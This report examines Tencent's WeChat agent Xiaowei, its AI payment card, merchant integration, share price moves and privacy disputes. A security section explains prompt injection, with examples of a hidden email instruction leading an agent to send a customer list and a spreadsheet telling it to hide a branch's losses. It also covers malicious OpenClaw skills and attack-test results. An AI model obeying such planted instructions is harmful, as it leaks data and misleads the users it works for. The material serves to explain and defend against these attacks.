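WeChat's AI cannot recommend or call the mini programs of merchants that do neither, according to WeChat guidance quoted by TMTPost. There is no deadline or fine, and Coinlive adds that a mini program's existing service continues as before. So a café that stays out loses nothing at first, but it would start losing orders if many of its customers got used to asking Xiaowei for coffee. Connecting doesn't guarantee orders, since under the guidance merchants get only a chance of being recommended.

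Most merchants also couldn't offer development mode to their customers at first. In June, Tencent Cloud warned developers that they couldn't yet submit development-mode code for review and should keep it out of the live versions of their mini programs. TMTPost reported the same restriction on 28 October. Its article seems out of date about the tools for testing a connection, because Tencent had released a new one on 15 July. But if it is right about the restriction, ordinary merchants could offer only automatic mode for at least the first four and a half months.

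Large companies had a head start. According to TMTPost, Trip.com told the Chinese magazine Caijing that it had connected through development mode in mid-April, almost two months before the guidance came out. Tencent had presumably worked with it directly. A few big companies could build good connections, while everyone else had to wait or rely on WeChat's automatic analysis, which helps explain Lau's remark in November that Xiaowei needed more connections.

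### The AI card

On 17 June, WeChat Pay launched what it calls an AI card, a separate balance within the user's WeChat wallet that holds money for an agent to spend. According to Caijing's *微信支付发布AI专属卡 WorkBuddy率先接入* (2026), the user opens the card, moves money into it, and can move the money out at any time. The agent doesn't receive the account password and can't touch the main balance.

The card's balance effectively limits what the agent can spend. A user who puts in 200 yuan can lose at most 200 yuan through the agent unless they add more.

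The card worked first with WorkBuddy, and only for Meituan services such as group-buying deals, which are discounted vouchers for restaurants and other local businesses. DoNews reported that it required WorkBuddy version 5.1.1 on a Mac. A user could ask WorkBuddy on the computer for a nearby dinner deal. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 18)* (2026), WorkBuddy suggested deals based on the user's location and preferences, then started a payment from the card. The user approved it on the phone.

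According to WeChat's developer guide, an order through a mini program goes to the ordinary WeChat Pay checkout, so Xiaowei doesn't need the card to order a coffee. In its June article on Xiaowei, TMTPost described the card as a separate spending allowance for that agent. But WeChat Pay named only WorkBuddy when it announced the card and said that other agents would follow. Xiaowei may use it later.

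### Whether the user must approve each payment

When the agent pays with the AI card, the user must confirm each order on their phone before the payment goes through, according to WeChat Pay's announcement, which Caijing reproduced. WeChat's promotional text, quoted by DoNews, says the same.

Some summaries are less clear about whether the user must approve a payment. Caixin's *Tencent Lets AI Agent Make Purchases Through WeChat Pay* (2026) describes a transaction in which "AI initiates payments and completes fund deductions", and its opening summary doesn't mention approval. TMTPost's June article reports both that the AI can complete purchases by itself within the limit and that the user must confirm the key steps.

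Tencent caused much of this confusion. In its announcement, it promised "automated" spending, from recommendation to payment, and only later explained that the user confirms each order. In the promotional text, it compared the card to money given to someone running an errand so that they don't have to come back halfway to ask for cash, although the agent still has to come back to ask for permission.

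The user must tap to confirm every payment, which lets them stop a bad purchase. The separate balance is still useful because people tend to stop reading prompts they see often, and it limits how much they can lose if they approve a bad purchase without looking.

TechNode reports that the card now also works with OpenClaw and DeepSeek Harness, another agent platform, and can pay for more than 700 skills on Tencent's SkillHub. Each payment still needs final confirmation on a phone.

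Xiaowei also deliberately stops before payment. Lau said in August that the prototype could technically run complex tasks, but Tencent had set it up so that the user steps in and confirms along the way, according to 虎嗅网. Stopping for payment is a minor interruption when ordering a single coffee, but it would be more annoying for someone who wants an agent to top up a phone whenever the credit runs low. Alibaba's payment service Alipay allows for this by letting users either approve each payment or set a small limit for automatic ones, as Yicai Global's *China's Alipay Launches World's First AI Wallet for Agentic Shopping* explains.

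UnionPay, China's main bank card network, expects payments by agents to develop in stages, Caixin (2026) reported in April. In UnionPay's view, today's agents assist with purchases, and automatic payments for simple things such as phone credit will come next. Agents that act on vague requests without supervision would come last and would need new rules for risk and refunds. WeChat was still at the first of these stages.

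### What merchants hope to gain

The first partners included some of China's largest internet companies. Cheng's *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* (2026) describes their plans:

- The online retailer JD planned to use agents for shopping, food delivery and logistics.
- KFC's Chinese business planned to let people order in ordinary language while the system found restaurants nearby.
- Trip.com had connected its flight and hotel bookings and its trip planning.
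- Poizon, a fashion marketplace, planned to offer product recommendations.

The electronics maker TCL said it had finished connecting and testing its mini programs for televisions and air conditioners and wanted to add more products, according to CHEAA. These were statements of intent from companies that had just joined a prominent project, and none included figures for extra sales.

Xiaowei could still bring in orders from customers who can't be bothered to search for a mini program, choose a branch and work through a menu, by letting them order with one sentence. 卫夕指北 also thinks it could help small developers whose mini programs nobody finds today, since it could suggest them whenever they fit a request.

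Connecting well costs money, and some merchants will pay someone else to do it. Weimob, which makes mini programs for shops, joined the first test group and said its customers would be able to connect through its software.

The work may also be hard to reuse. WeChat's system is based on a customised version of the MCP standard, and TMTPost points out that a skill written for it works only in WeChat. A café that also wants orders from other companies' agents may have to describe its menu again for each of them.

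### Who keeps the customer

For now, orders go through the merchant's own mini program, and the merchant keeps the customer's membership and order history, according to 虎嗅网. A function in a café's mini program, for example, identifies the customer through their WeChat login, so it can add a coffee the agent orders to their loyalty account just as it would for an order made by hand.

But the merchant in this sense can be a platform rather than the shop that makes the drink. In the newspaper's test, Xiaowei opened Meituan's mini program, so the customer was at least as much Meituan's as the drinks shop's. Shops that already sell through Meituan are used to this, but a shop that invested in its own mini program to reach customers directly would have more reason to worry if Xiaowei usually chose Meituan.

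Merchants may also lose the customer's attention. A customer who never opens the café's pages doesn't see the new cake or the advertisement that helps pay for the mini program. TMTPost notes that there is no clear way to tell whether Xiaowei or the customer's own habit brought in an order. This makes it harder for merchants to judge whether the connection was worth its cost.

### Who decides which shop Xiaowei recommends

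Tencent decides how Xiaowei ranks merchants, and by late October it had not published the rules. Merchants knew the scores they needed to qualify, but not how Xiaowei chose between two cafés that both qualified.

TMTPost reports that the rules for ranking mini programs under this system are secret. The same article argues that long-established mini programs have no advantage over well-built new ones, but TMTPost has no way of knowing this without the rules.

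Tencent has a commercial interest in which merchants Xiaowei recommends. 虎嗅网 reports that Tencent's marketing services earned 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. Businesses buy much of this advertising to attract customers, whom Xiaowei could now direct to them or to a competitor. Tencent also runs WeChat Shops, its own system for online stores. In June, 卫夕指北 noticed that Xiaowei's product results linked to these shops and saw this as a promising source of revenue. The links give merchants who sell elsewhere a reason to ask whether the ranking is fair.

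On the August results call, an analyst worried that one-sentence orders would reduce Tencent's advertising income because users would see fewer pages. Lau said they would not, and compared the change to the move from QQ to WeChat, which he said had multiplied QQ's value more than tenfold. The comparison explains his optimism about Tencent but gives merchants little reassurance. 虎嗅网 expects them to compete for the agent's recommendation as they now compete for the user's attention. If Tencent sold places in those recommendations, it could maintain its income, while a café would pay for recommendations to reach the same customers.

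### Who pays for the AI

Every use of the AI costs money, and Cheng notes that it is unclear whether WeChat, mini-program operators or merchants will pay. Fu Weigang, head of the SIFL Institute, a Chinese research organisation, told Cheng that the overall cost could be significant if WeChat offered these features to its 1.4 billion users. He also doubted the demand, saying that users still hesitate to let AI make decisions for them and that many automated functions have yet to prove useful once the attention drawn by low prices fades.

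The scheduling tasks in Sun's test of QClaw cost about 1.4 yuan each. At that rate, a coffee order would use up nearly 5% of a 30-yuan sale, which is a lot for a café. Xiaowei should cost much less because it uses a small model and because calling a ready-made function takes fewer steps than operating a computer. Who pays these costs therefore matters more for long tasks, such as planning a trip, than for coffee orders.

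Fu's point about demand is stronger. Buying a coffee in a familiar mini program already takes only a few taps, and a Xiaowei user still has to check the order and pay. The agent saves more effort when the user doesn't know which shop to use, which is also when its choice of shop matters most.

### Who answers for a wrong order

The developer guides divide the technical work between WeChat and the merchant, but they don't specify who pays when an order goes wrong. Some cases are fairly easy to judge. If the card shows the right drink and the café makes the wrong one, the café should correct the order. A user who approves a card showing the wrong branch had a fair chance to notice the mistake.

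Asking for confirmation also creates a record that a person approved the payment. Caixin's April report explains that payment systems are designed on the assumption that a real person is making each purchase, and that agents upset the fraud and liability rules based on it.

The record doesn't cover every mistake. If the card shows "less sugar" but the café's function orders normal sugar, the user approved the right drink and the fault lies in the merchant's code. In automatic mode, the same mistake could come from WeChat's analysis of the café's pages, and the café neither wrote nor checked that analysis. The café would probably still refund the drink, because the customer would complain to the shop, but it would have a good argument that Tencent should bear the cost.

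Finding the cause requires a log of what the model did. Since 24 June, WeChat has let developers replay the conversations in which they and their trial users tested a connection, but the tool doesn't cover ordinary customers' orders. TMTPost, citing trade press, reports that China is preparing a compulsory national security standard for agents that would require clear authorisation and traceable actions.

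## Security warnings and privacy disputes

An agent that can read a company's files or a person's messages can do a lot of harm. In March 2026, Chinese authorities issued a series of warnings about OpenClaw, the agent inside QClaw. In September, WeChat users complained about what Xiaowei reads.

### Why agents are riskier than chatbots

An agent may act on a misunderstanding before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot that misunderstands a question gives a bad answer that the user can ignore.

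One danger is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a page, file or message. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise emails from suppliers, and one email contains a hidden request for the customer list. The language model receives both the worker's request and the email as text, and it may follow the hidden request as if it came from the worker. An agent with access to the customer list and the email account could then send the list, whereas a chatbot without tools could at worst write a strange summary.

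Attackers can also use skills, which can contain harmful code or instructions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 230 harmful skills between 27 January and 1 February, some on OpenClaw's official registry. The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading programs. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites research in which simpler scanning methods missed up to 89% of malicious skills, partly because harmful instructions can be written in ordinary sentences instead of code.

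A badly configured copy of OpenClaw may also accept connections from anyone on the internet, because the software takes commands remotely. *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a security notice on a Chinese university's website, puts the number of exposed installations worldwide at more than 340,000, whether or not anyone has broken into them.

The notice also warns about the paid installers who appeared during the craze, since a dishonest one could plant malware or steal the customer's access keys.

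An agent can also cause harm without an attacker if it misunderstands its user and deletes important emails or sends out passwords. According to the university's notice, this is especially common with small or old models. Tencent chose a small model for Xiaowei to save money, which is another reason for Xiaowei to ask the user before it pays or sends a message.

### How OpenClaw and AutoClaw did in tests

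*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 102 of 205 test attacks succeeded against AutoClaw, an agent derived from OpenClaw.

Attempts to gather information about the system worked 13 times out of 14, but attempts to send data out, spread to other machines or cause damage succeeded much less often. An attacker could therefore learn a lot about a user's computer but would find it harder to do serious harm, at least with the methods tested.

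*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites another set of tests, in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. Prompt injection was among the hardest attacks to stop.

These figures show that OpenClaw's default settings leave users to do much of the work of protecting themselves. They do not measure an ordinary user's chance of becoming a victim, because the researchers chose the attacks and few people will face most of them. Relying on users for protection is a problem for beginners, like most of the people who queued outside Tencent's headquarters. The guide for non-technical users includes a skill that changes the most important settings for them, but beginners then have to trust one more skill.

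### The official warnings of March 2026

China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, issued an alert on the evening of 10 March, the day Tencent announced QClaw's internal test. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reported that CNCERT called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and noted that the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click installation. Tencent's cloud platform was one of them, and Lu reports that more than 100,000 people were using OpenClaw on it that month.

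In an alert about OpenClaw, CNCERT warned of mistaken deletions, malicious plugins and publicly known vulnerabilities (Global Times, *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral*, 2026). It also said that people had already caused serious security problems by installing and using OpenClaw improperly (Liao and Chen, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, 2026).

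The industry ministry was also worried about badly configured installations. On 11 March, its vulnerability database published a list of "six dos and six don'ts" for using OpenClaw in offices, IT operations, personal assistance and financial trading. The advice included installing official updates, keeping the software off the open internet as far as possible, and giving it only the permissions it needs, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).

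A national research centre for industrial security then warned factories and engineering firms about OpenClaw, as reported on 13 March in *Release Risk Warning Bulletin for Industrial Sector OpenClaw Applications* (2026). The centre was concerned that OpenClaw's unclear trust boundaries and lasting memory become dangerous without good control of permissions. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association released guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to Cui (2026) in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. Tencent launched ClawBot the same day.

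These agencies mostly told people how to use OpenClaw more safely. But Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some had to report existing installations to their superiors so that security staff could check and possibly remove them. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), some employees also couldn't install it on personal phones that used the company's network.

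The notices are not public, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* is too strong, because Bloomberg's sources described warnings to many organisations and bans for only some employees. Tom's Hardware also reports that China's central bank issued its own warning about AI in finance.

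A bank employee who had to avoid OpenClaw presumably had to avoid QClaw too. But the restrictions did not mean that the government had rejected agents. Tencent has plans for WorkBuddy in Guangdong's government offices, and Shenzhen Government Online describes a "Government Lobster", an agent that runs inside a government network and uses the security of its existing cloud.

### Subsidies in the same weeks

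While national agencies were warning about OpenClaw, local governments were offering money to people who built things with it. Longgang district in Shenzhen published its draft measures on 7 March, and a high-tech zone in Wuxi followed two days later. Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) reports that Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan. Yicai's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* reports that in Longgang, companies that contributed important code or made skills for industry could receive up to 2 million yuan, in addition to the larger investments in one-person companies.

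Yuqi Cheng of the consultancy Sinolytics counted six districts that published such drafts within a week, with up to 20 million yuan in support for each recipient (Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*). The others were in Changshu, Hefei, Hangzhou and Nanjing. Beijing and Shanghai offered no subsidies specifically for OpenClaw, though Shanghai promoted it through a developer competition.

The two policies are partly compatible. A district can pay a start-up to build a useful skill while a bank keeps OpenClaw off its computers. Investors and officials could also reasonably expect the software to become safer as more developers worked on it.

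But Longgang also encouraged platforms to install OpenClaw for free, which is harder to reconcile with the warnings. Free installation mainly helps people who can't set up the software themselves, and they are the least likely to know how to limit its permissions or check a skill. Reuters' *China Tech Hubs Fund Super-Efficient One-Person Companies Using OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) noted on 9 March that regulators were already warning about OpenClaw's access to personal data, so the districts had some notice of the problem. Their measures were still drafts and gave maximum amounts, so we can't tell from them how much anyone received.

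### What Tencent's protections cover

The protections Tencent describes, such as WorkBuddy's sandbox and approval prompts and QClaw's permission settings, limit what an agent can do after something goes wrong, but they don't prevent the language model from obeying a hidden instruction. In the earlier example of a sales manager with twelve spreadsheets, one file might contain text telling the agent to leave out a branch's losses. WorkBuddy could do so without triggering a prompt, because it is allowed to save reports in the task's folder. A prompt would be more useful against an instruction to delete the folder, if the manager read the prompt before clicking.

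WorkBuddy can also use skills written for OpenClaw, so the people who install them still need to know where they come from.

Tencent's products are probably left exposed to the internet less often than OpenClaw. Most people who expose OpenClaw do so by mistake, and users of WorkBuddy and QClaw have fewer settings to get wrong. But if Tencent chose a bad setting, it would affect every user of that product.

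Most of the evidence for these protections comes from Tencent. Reviewers have generally tested whether the agents could complete tasks, not whether they could resist attacks. Sun's review of QClaw, for example, included no attempt to trick it.

Tests of OpenClaw are relevant to QClaw, which contains OpenClaw, although Tencent's choice of models and settings could make QClaw safer or less safe. The tests provide little information about WorkBuddy, which is different software. QClaw's users are now moving to WorkBuddy, so an independent test of it would be particularly useful.

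### The September dispute over Xiaowei

A source at Tencent told Lu in March that the main difficulties in building the WeChat agent were security, access controls and keeping the service stable for more than a billion users. The source said the model was not especially difficult.

According to 虎嗅网, WeChat had gradually been giving AI access to more private material. When WeChat added DeepSeek to its search in February 2025, Tencent said the AI would use only public information. Yuanbao could later read what users forwarded to it, and Xiaowei could read chats directly. In August 2026, WeChat began testing a tool that reads a user's pictures and draft text to write posts for Moments, WeChat's feed for sharing with friends.

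Some testers enjoyed this. In June, TMTPost described screenshots in which a user asked Xiaowei what videos their friends had been liking, and it collected the ones several friends had liked. The user could have found each like manually, but few people expect a friend to compile them.

On 15 September, a blogger posted that Xiaowei could read deleted chats and that users couldn't turn it off. The topic "WeChat AI privacy" quickly became one of the most searched on the social network Weibo. A WeChat employee who posts as 客村小蒋 (Kecun Xiaojiang) replied the same day. Jiemian News also obtained answers from Tencent's customer service (*AI助手小微偷看用户隐私？微信回应*, 2026).

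| Question | Tencent's answer | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Can Xiaowei see deleted material? | It can see nothing that the user can't see, and deleted Moments posts are off limits | Users can delete something and ask about it, but a refusal doesn't prove that Xiaowei has no access |
| When does it read chats? | Only when the user taps "Ask Xiaowei" in a chat | Researchers may be able to study what the app sends and when |
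| Does it keep them? | It discards the original messages after the answer | Nothing that happens on Tencent's servers |
| Does Tencent train models on them? | No, according to customer service | Nothing without access to Tencent's training data |

The employee said that posts claiming Xiaowei "directly reads chat records" were false. The objection is reasonable if the posts meant that Xiaowei constantly reads everyone's chats. But Xiaowei does read chat records when a user asks it to, so the disagreement is about when it reads them and how many.

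The reports differ on which chat records the employee said Xiaowei reads. Jiemian News and Red Star News' *“微信AI隐私”冲上热搜，微信员工回应* (2026) quote the employee as saying that it reads the records the user specifies. The Paper's *微信回应“AI助手小微隐私质疑”* (2026), published 46 minutes before Red Star's article, quotes the employee as saying that it reads "the most recent chat information". The employee may have edited the post in between. Customer service's answer was closer to The Paper's version: Xiaowei reads recent information from the screen the user has open.

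When a user asks Xiaowei to summarize ten messages about dinner, the user controls what information it receives if it reads only those ten, but reading the latest few hundred may also give it a friend's medical news from that morning.

The blogger was worried about deleted chats, but the employee's reply used deleted Moments posts as its example. The general rule that Xiaowei sees only what the user can see should cover both, although the employee did not say so directly.

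Tencent also said that Xiaowei reads chats "locally" from the WeChat app. This describes only where Xiaowei gets the messages, though many people will take it to mean that they stay on the phone. According to WeChat's developer guide, the model interprets requests on Tencent's servers, so the text of a chat very likely goes there too when a user asks for a summary.

Customer service told Jiemian News that users can turn off Xiaowei's memory under "Memory and privacy" in its settings. It is unclear from Tencent's answers about the original messages whether Xiaowei remembers facts from them, such as a friend's new address, after discarding the messages themselves. In June, customer service had said that Xiaowei itself was a built-in function that users couldn't yet disable.

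Limiting an agent to what the user can see does not protect the other people in a chat, who may not have agreed to let an AI summarise their messages. The same objection applied to ByteDance's phone assistant, though Tencent has a better claim to handle WeChat messages because they already pass through its servers.

Independent researchers could answer some of these questions. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab studies apps by analysing the data they send over the network, a method it explains in *Should We Chat, Too?* (2024). Its earlier *Privacy in the WeChat Ecosystem Explained* (2023) found that WeChat collected more data about people's use of the app than its privacy policy disclosed. That finding is a good reason not to rely on Tencent's description alone, though it came three years before Xiaowei and isn't evidence that Tencent misused chats in 2026. A similar study could show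 whether WeChat sends messages when nobody has asked Xiaowei anything. Finding out what Tencent keeps or uses for training would take an audit inside the company.

### The rules for a public release

The Financial Times's sources mentioned a compliance process for the WeChat agent but did not describe it. It very likely includes China's requirement, in force since 2023, that companies offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion assess its security and register it with the authorities. Regulators still apply this requirement to new kinds of assistant. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in *人工智能月刊* (2026) that seven AI services running on phones completed registration in July.

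The sources expected the process to come before any outside test. An outside test began the same month as their report, so either the process was quick or Tencent could run a small test before finishing it.

China also issued its first national policy specifically on agents in 2026. On 8 May, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other bodies published guidelines to promote agents and make them safer. In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration named leaks of private information, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the main risks. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* lists the main requirements:

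- Users must keep the final decision and be able to see what an agent does.
- Agents in high-risk fields, such as healthcare and public safety, face compulsory standards, registration and possible recalls.
- Companies in low-risk fields mostly regulate themselves.

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document implementation guidelines, and much of it calls for standards that officials and companies had yet to develop, so "regulations" is a strong word for it. Xiaowei's confirmation step before payment fits the requirement that users make the final decision. It is less clear which risk category Xiaowei belongs in. Ordering coffee is surely low-risk, but Xiaowei can also open mini programs to book hospital appointments, which officials could either group with medical advice or treat separately.

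Several further measures followed:

- On 3 July, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for internet services in general. They would require a security assessment for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). WeChat is an obvious example.
- Also in July, a national standards committee published a guide to deploying agents safely. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner based a checklist on it the next month, advising people to get agents from official sources and to check that the installation files are genuine (PCPD, 2026).
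- On 6 November, the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. Manufacturers must assess the risks, and an update that adds an agent to devices already in use needs a plan and an expert review (Xinhua, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, 2026).

The November notice is mainly about phone assistants from companies such as Honor and Huawei, not Xiaowei, which comes with WeChat. But the notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents to use their apps. This supports Tencent's position that a phone's assistant needs WeChat's permission as well as the user's.

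Tencent has also helped to write voluntary rules for agents. In November, it launched a pact at the World Internet Conference with 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance's Douyin. Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports that the pact covers trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them. Xiaowei AI Social, in which two people's assistants talk to each other, will need rules of this kind, but a voluntary pact depends on companies' willingness to follow it.

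## What the share price did and what it can show

Tencent's shares rose 7.3% on 10 March 2026, the day after it launched WorkBuddy, and lost the whole gain by 19 March. They rose by even more on 2 June, after a report that Tencent had a working prototype of its WeChat agent. By 19 November they were well below the price they had been at before either rise.

A share price reflects some information about new products, because investors trade on the profits they expect. But Tencent's price also responds to its games, its advertising and the mood in the Hong Kong market, so it is easy to read too much into a single day's move.

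### Three figures for the rise in March

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up to 6.2% | The largest gain that Bloomberg had seen when it reported on trading during 10 March |
| 7.27% | The gain from the close on 9 March to the close on 10 March |
| 4.7% | The gain from the launches to a later date in March |

Accounts that give the gain as "about 6%", such as TMTPost's *Tencent Stock Price Surges 6% on Tuesday After Integrating OpenClaw*, use a midday figure. The shares kept rising and closed at about HK$553.50, up from about HK$516 the day before. China Daily's *Tencent, Zhipu shares jump on AI agents tapping into OpenClaw* (2026), updated after the market closed, reports the full gain of 7.3% and calls it Tencent's best day in a year.

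The third figure comes from GuruFocus' *Tencent Shares Rise 4.7% as AI Agent Push Challenges Alibaba*. It covers several days, so it isn't a lower estimate of the rise on 10 March. GuruFocus gives no starting date, but if it counted from the close on 9 March, the shares stood at about HK$540 when it wrote and had already lost about a third of the gain.

### What else happened on 10 March

Hong Kong's technology shares rose together that day. TMTPost reports that funds tracking them had fallen nearly 30% from their highs amid tensions in the Middle East and were recovering. Tencent led the rebound, but its shares would probably have risen somewhat even without a new agent.

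Investors were also enthusiastic about companies connected with OpenClaw. According to China Daily, shares in the AI company Zhipu rose 13% after it launched AutoClaw, its own version of the software. MiniMax rose 22%, although it had launched its OpenClaw-based agent in late February. If that enthusiasm could lift MiniMax so much without a new product, it very likely helped Tencent too.

Analysts at Citigroup added to the excitement by calling WorkBuddy's launch a "potential inflection point" for AI agents in mainland China. Their note is hard to treat as a separate cause because they wrote it in response to WorkBuddy, so anyone who bought shares after reading it was also responding indirectly to WorkBuddy.

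Tencent announced QClaw's internal test that afternoon, so the announcement can't explain gains earlier in the day. Z Finance had reported on the test two days before, though, and some investors may have seen that report.

The report about the WeChat agent cannot explain any of the rise in Hong Kong unless traders had heard about it in advance. The Information published it at 6 a.m. in California, which was 9 p.m. in Hong Kong, five hours after the market had closed, so investors there could not respond until 11 March. News stories that mention the rise alongside the WeChat plan therefore suggest a connection that the timing does not support.

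### How much of the rise belonged to Tencent

The usual way to remove the market's influence from a company's share price gain is to subtract the gain in a share index. The difference is called the excess return. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, is the obvious index to use for Tencent.

Neither China Daily nor TMTPost gives the index's move on 10 March. If the index rose 2%, Tencent beat it by about 5.3 percentage points, and if it rose 4%, by about 3.3 points. These figures slightly understate how far Tencent outpaced other companies, because Tencent is in the index and its own gain raised the index.

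Even an exact excess return, which would exclude the general rebound, would still combine the effects of WorkBuddy, QClaw, Citi's note and the OpenClaw craze. WorkBuddy had launched on the Monday, so some investors may have bought shares before Tuesday's trading began. The effect of those purchases would be in the starting price, not in the 7.27%.

The size of the gain is another reason to doubt that investors were simply putting a value on WorkBuddy. Tencent has about 9.1 billion shares, so a rise of HK$37.50 per share added roughly HK$340 billion (US$44 billion) to its market value. That is nearly as much as MiniMax was worth, which China Daily put at US$49 billion.

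At the closing price on 10 March, Tencent was worth about 20 times its 2025 profit. At the same ratio, an extra HK$340 billion corresponds to about US$2.2 billion more in annual profit. To earn that from WorkBuddy's $10 monthly plan, Tencent would need around 18 million subscribers, even if it had no costs. Investors often pay a higher multiple for a business they expect to grow quickly, so this doesn't prove that they overvalued WorkBuddy. But WorkBuddy was only on its second day, and a much simpler explanation for the rise is that investors were revising their view of Tencent's overall prospects in AI, in a market that was already rising.

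### The fall on 19 March

Tencent published its 2025 results on 18 March. Quarterly revenue was 194.4 billion yuan, slightly above the 193.5 billion analysts expected, according to *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (Mo and Kim, 2026). Net profit was also a little above the forecast.

The shares nevertheless closed 6.8% lower the next day, at HK$513, according to Zheng (2026) in *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says*. That was below the price before the rise of 10 March, so the gain had disappeared in seven trading days.

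The most likely cause is Martin Lau's statement to investors that Tencent would more than double its spending on Hunyuan, Yuanbao and other new AI products, from 18 billion yuan in 2025 to over 36 billion in 2026. He called this an upfront investment to create new value rather than an ongoing operating expense. The spending still reduces profit in the year Tencent makes it, so investors had reason to care less about what he called it.

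The 36 billion yuan is also only part of what Tencent spends on AI. Lau said the 2025 figure left out AI work on existing products and the cost of providing graphics processors to cloud customers. Capital expenditure, which is spending on data centres and other long-lasting equipment, is additional. Bank of America expected it to rise from 79.2 billion yuan in 2025 to 95 billion in 2026 and 120 billion in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *Market "Votes with its Feet" on AI Investment?* (2026).

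Tencent planned to pay for some of this by buying back fewer of its own shares. Buy-backs reduce the number of shares, so each remaining share is a slightly larger part of the company. Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans): Sees clear opportunity to ramp up AI investment* (2026) records that Tencent spent HK$80 billion in 2025 to buy back about 153.4 million shares. That is around 1.7% of the company. Tencent expected to spend less in 2026 but did not say how much less.

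Tencent offered shareholders a higher dividend in return, up 18% to HK$5.30 a share. The increase totals roughly HK$7 billion, so it would make up for only a small cut in buy-backs.

The fall looks reasonable given Bank of America's response. The bank cut its profit forecasts by 4% for 2026 and 3% for 2027 because of the AI spending, but still recommended buying the shares. If investors keep paying the same multiple of profit, a 4% lower forecast means a 4% lower share price. Hong Kong's main index, the Hang Seng, fell 2% on 19 March, and Tencent fell 4.8 percentage points more than that, which is close to what the bank's new forecast would justify.

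Lau also confirmed the WeChat agent on the same call. This was the first time since the leak that investors had heard about the project from Tencent itself, and the shares fell. The fall doesn't mean that they disliked the agent, since they had known about the project for at least eight days, Lau gave no date for it, and the spending plans were the bigger surprise. But anyone who counts the rise on 10 March as approval of Tencent's agents also has to explain the fall on 19 March.

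The shares continued to fall. Longport's *Hong Kong Stocks Close* lists them at HK$481.60 on 30 March, 13% below their close on 10 March. The Hang Seng Tech Index lost about 7% over the same period, so the market's fall explains only a little over half of the decline.

### The WeChat report of 2 June

On 2 June the shares rose 10.46% to close at HK$481.60, coincidentally the same price as on 30 March. Caixin's *Tencent Gains $53 Billion in Value on Reports of WeChat AI Agents* (2026) calls this Tencent's biggest one-day gain in over three years and puts the increase in market value at about HK$415.8 billion.

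The shares rose as investors learned of the Financial Times's new report on the prototype, so the timing is consistent with the report causing the rise. Yu writes in *Tencent jumps after report it's set to launch WeChat AI agent* that a Tencent spokesperson declined to comment, so investors were relying on unnamed sources.

The price before the jump was about HK$436, based on Caixin's figures (HK$481.60 divided by 1.1046). That is 21% below the close of 10 March, so the shares had lost all of the March gain and much more. Even after their best day in years, they were 13% below the March close and about 20% down since the start of 2026.

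A rising market again accounted for part of Tencent's gain. The Hang Seng Tech Index rose more than 4% on 2 June, which Yu attributes partly to good news from the delivery company Meituan and from electric car makers. Subtracting 4% from Tencent's gain leaves an excess return of around 6 percentage points.

Some of the index's rise came from Tencent. If Tencent made up 8% of the index, its jump contributed about 0.8 points, and the other companies rose by an average of about 3.4%, around 7 points less than Tencent. The 8% weight is an assumption, but at any plausible weight, the rise in the other companies' shares explains less than half of Tencent's jump.

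Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée told Yu that Tencent's shares had performed so badly in 2026 because investors saw the company as behind in AI. Ling said a successful agent could change this view, though there was "very little detail" so far. This helps explain how an unconfirmed report could add so much value. The shares had fallen since the start of the year, and the report gave investors a reason to reconsider whether Tencent was behind.

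They fell about 3% the next day. That still left roughly two-thirds of the jump in place, and Tencent was worth HK$4.25 trillion.

### After the November results

The June gain didn't last either. The shares closed at HK$376 on 17 November, the day before Tencent published its third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Closes at HK$376 Ahead of Board Review of Third-Quarter Results* (2026). That was 14% below their price before the 2 June report.

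The results disappointed investors. Revenue rose 8% from a year earlier to 207.3 billion yuan, below the forecast of 210.5 billion. Operating profit missed its forecast by much more, at 59.2 billion yuan against 66.6 billion, as 金融界's *腾讯：Q3营收低于预期，调整后净利同比下降6%* (2026) reported. Adjusted net profit was in line with the forecast.

AI spending was a large part of the problem. Tencent's new AI products lost 15.2 billion yuan in the quarter, nearly as much as the company had spent on Hunyuan and Yuanbao in all of 2025. Tencent's third-quarter announcement also shows that its general and administrative expenses, which include research and development, rose 29%.

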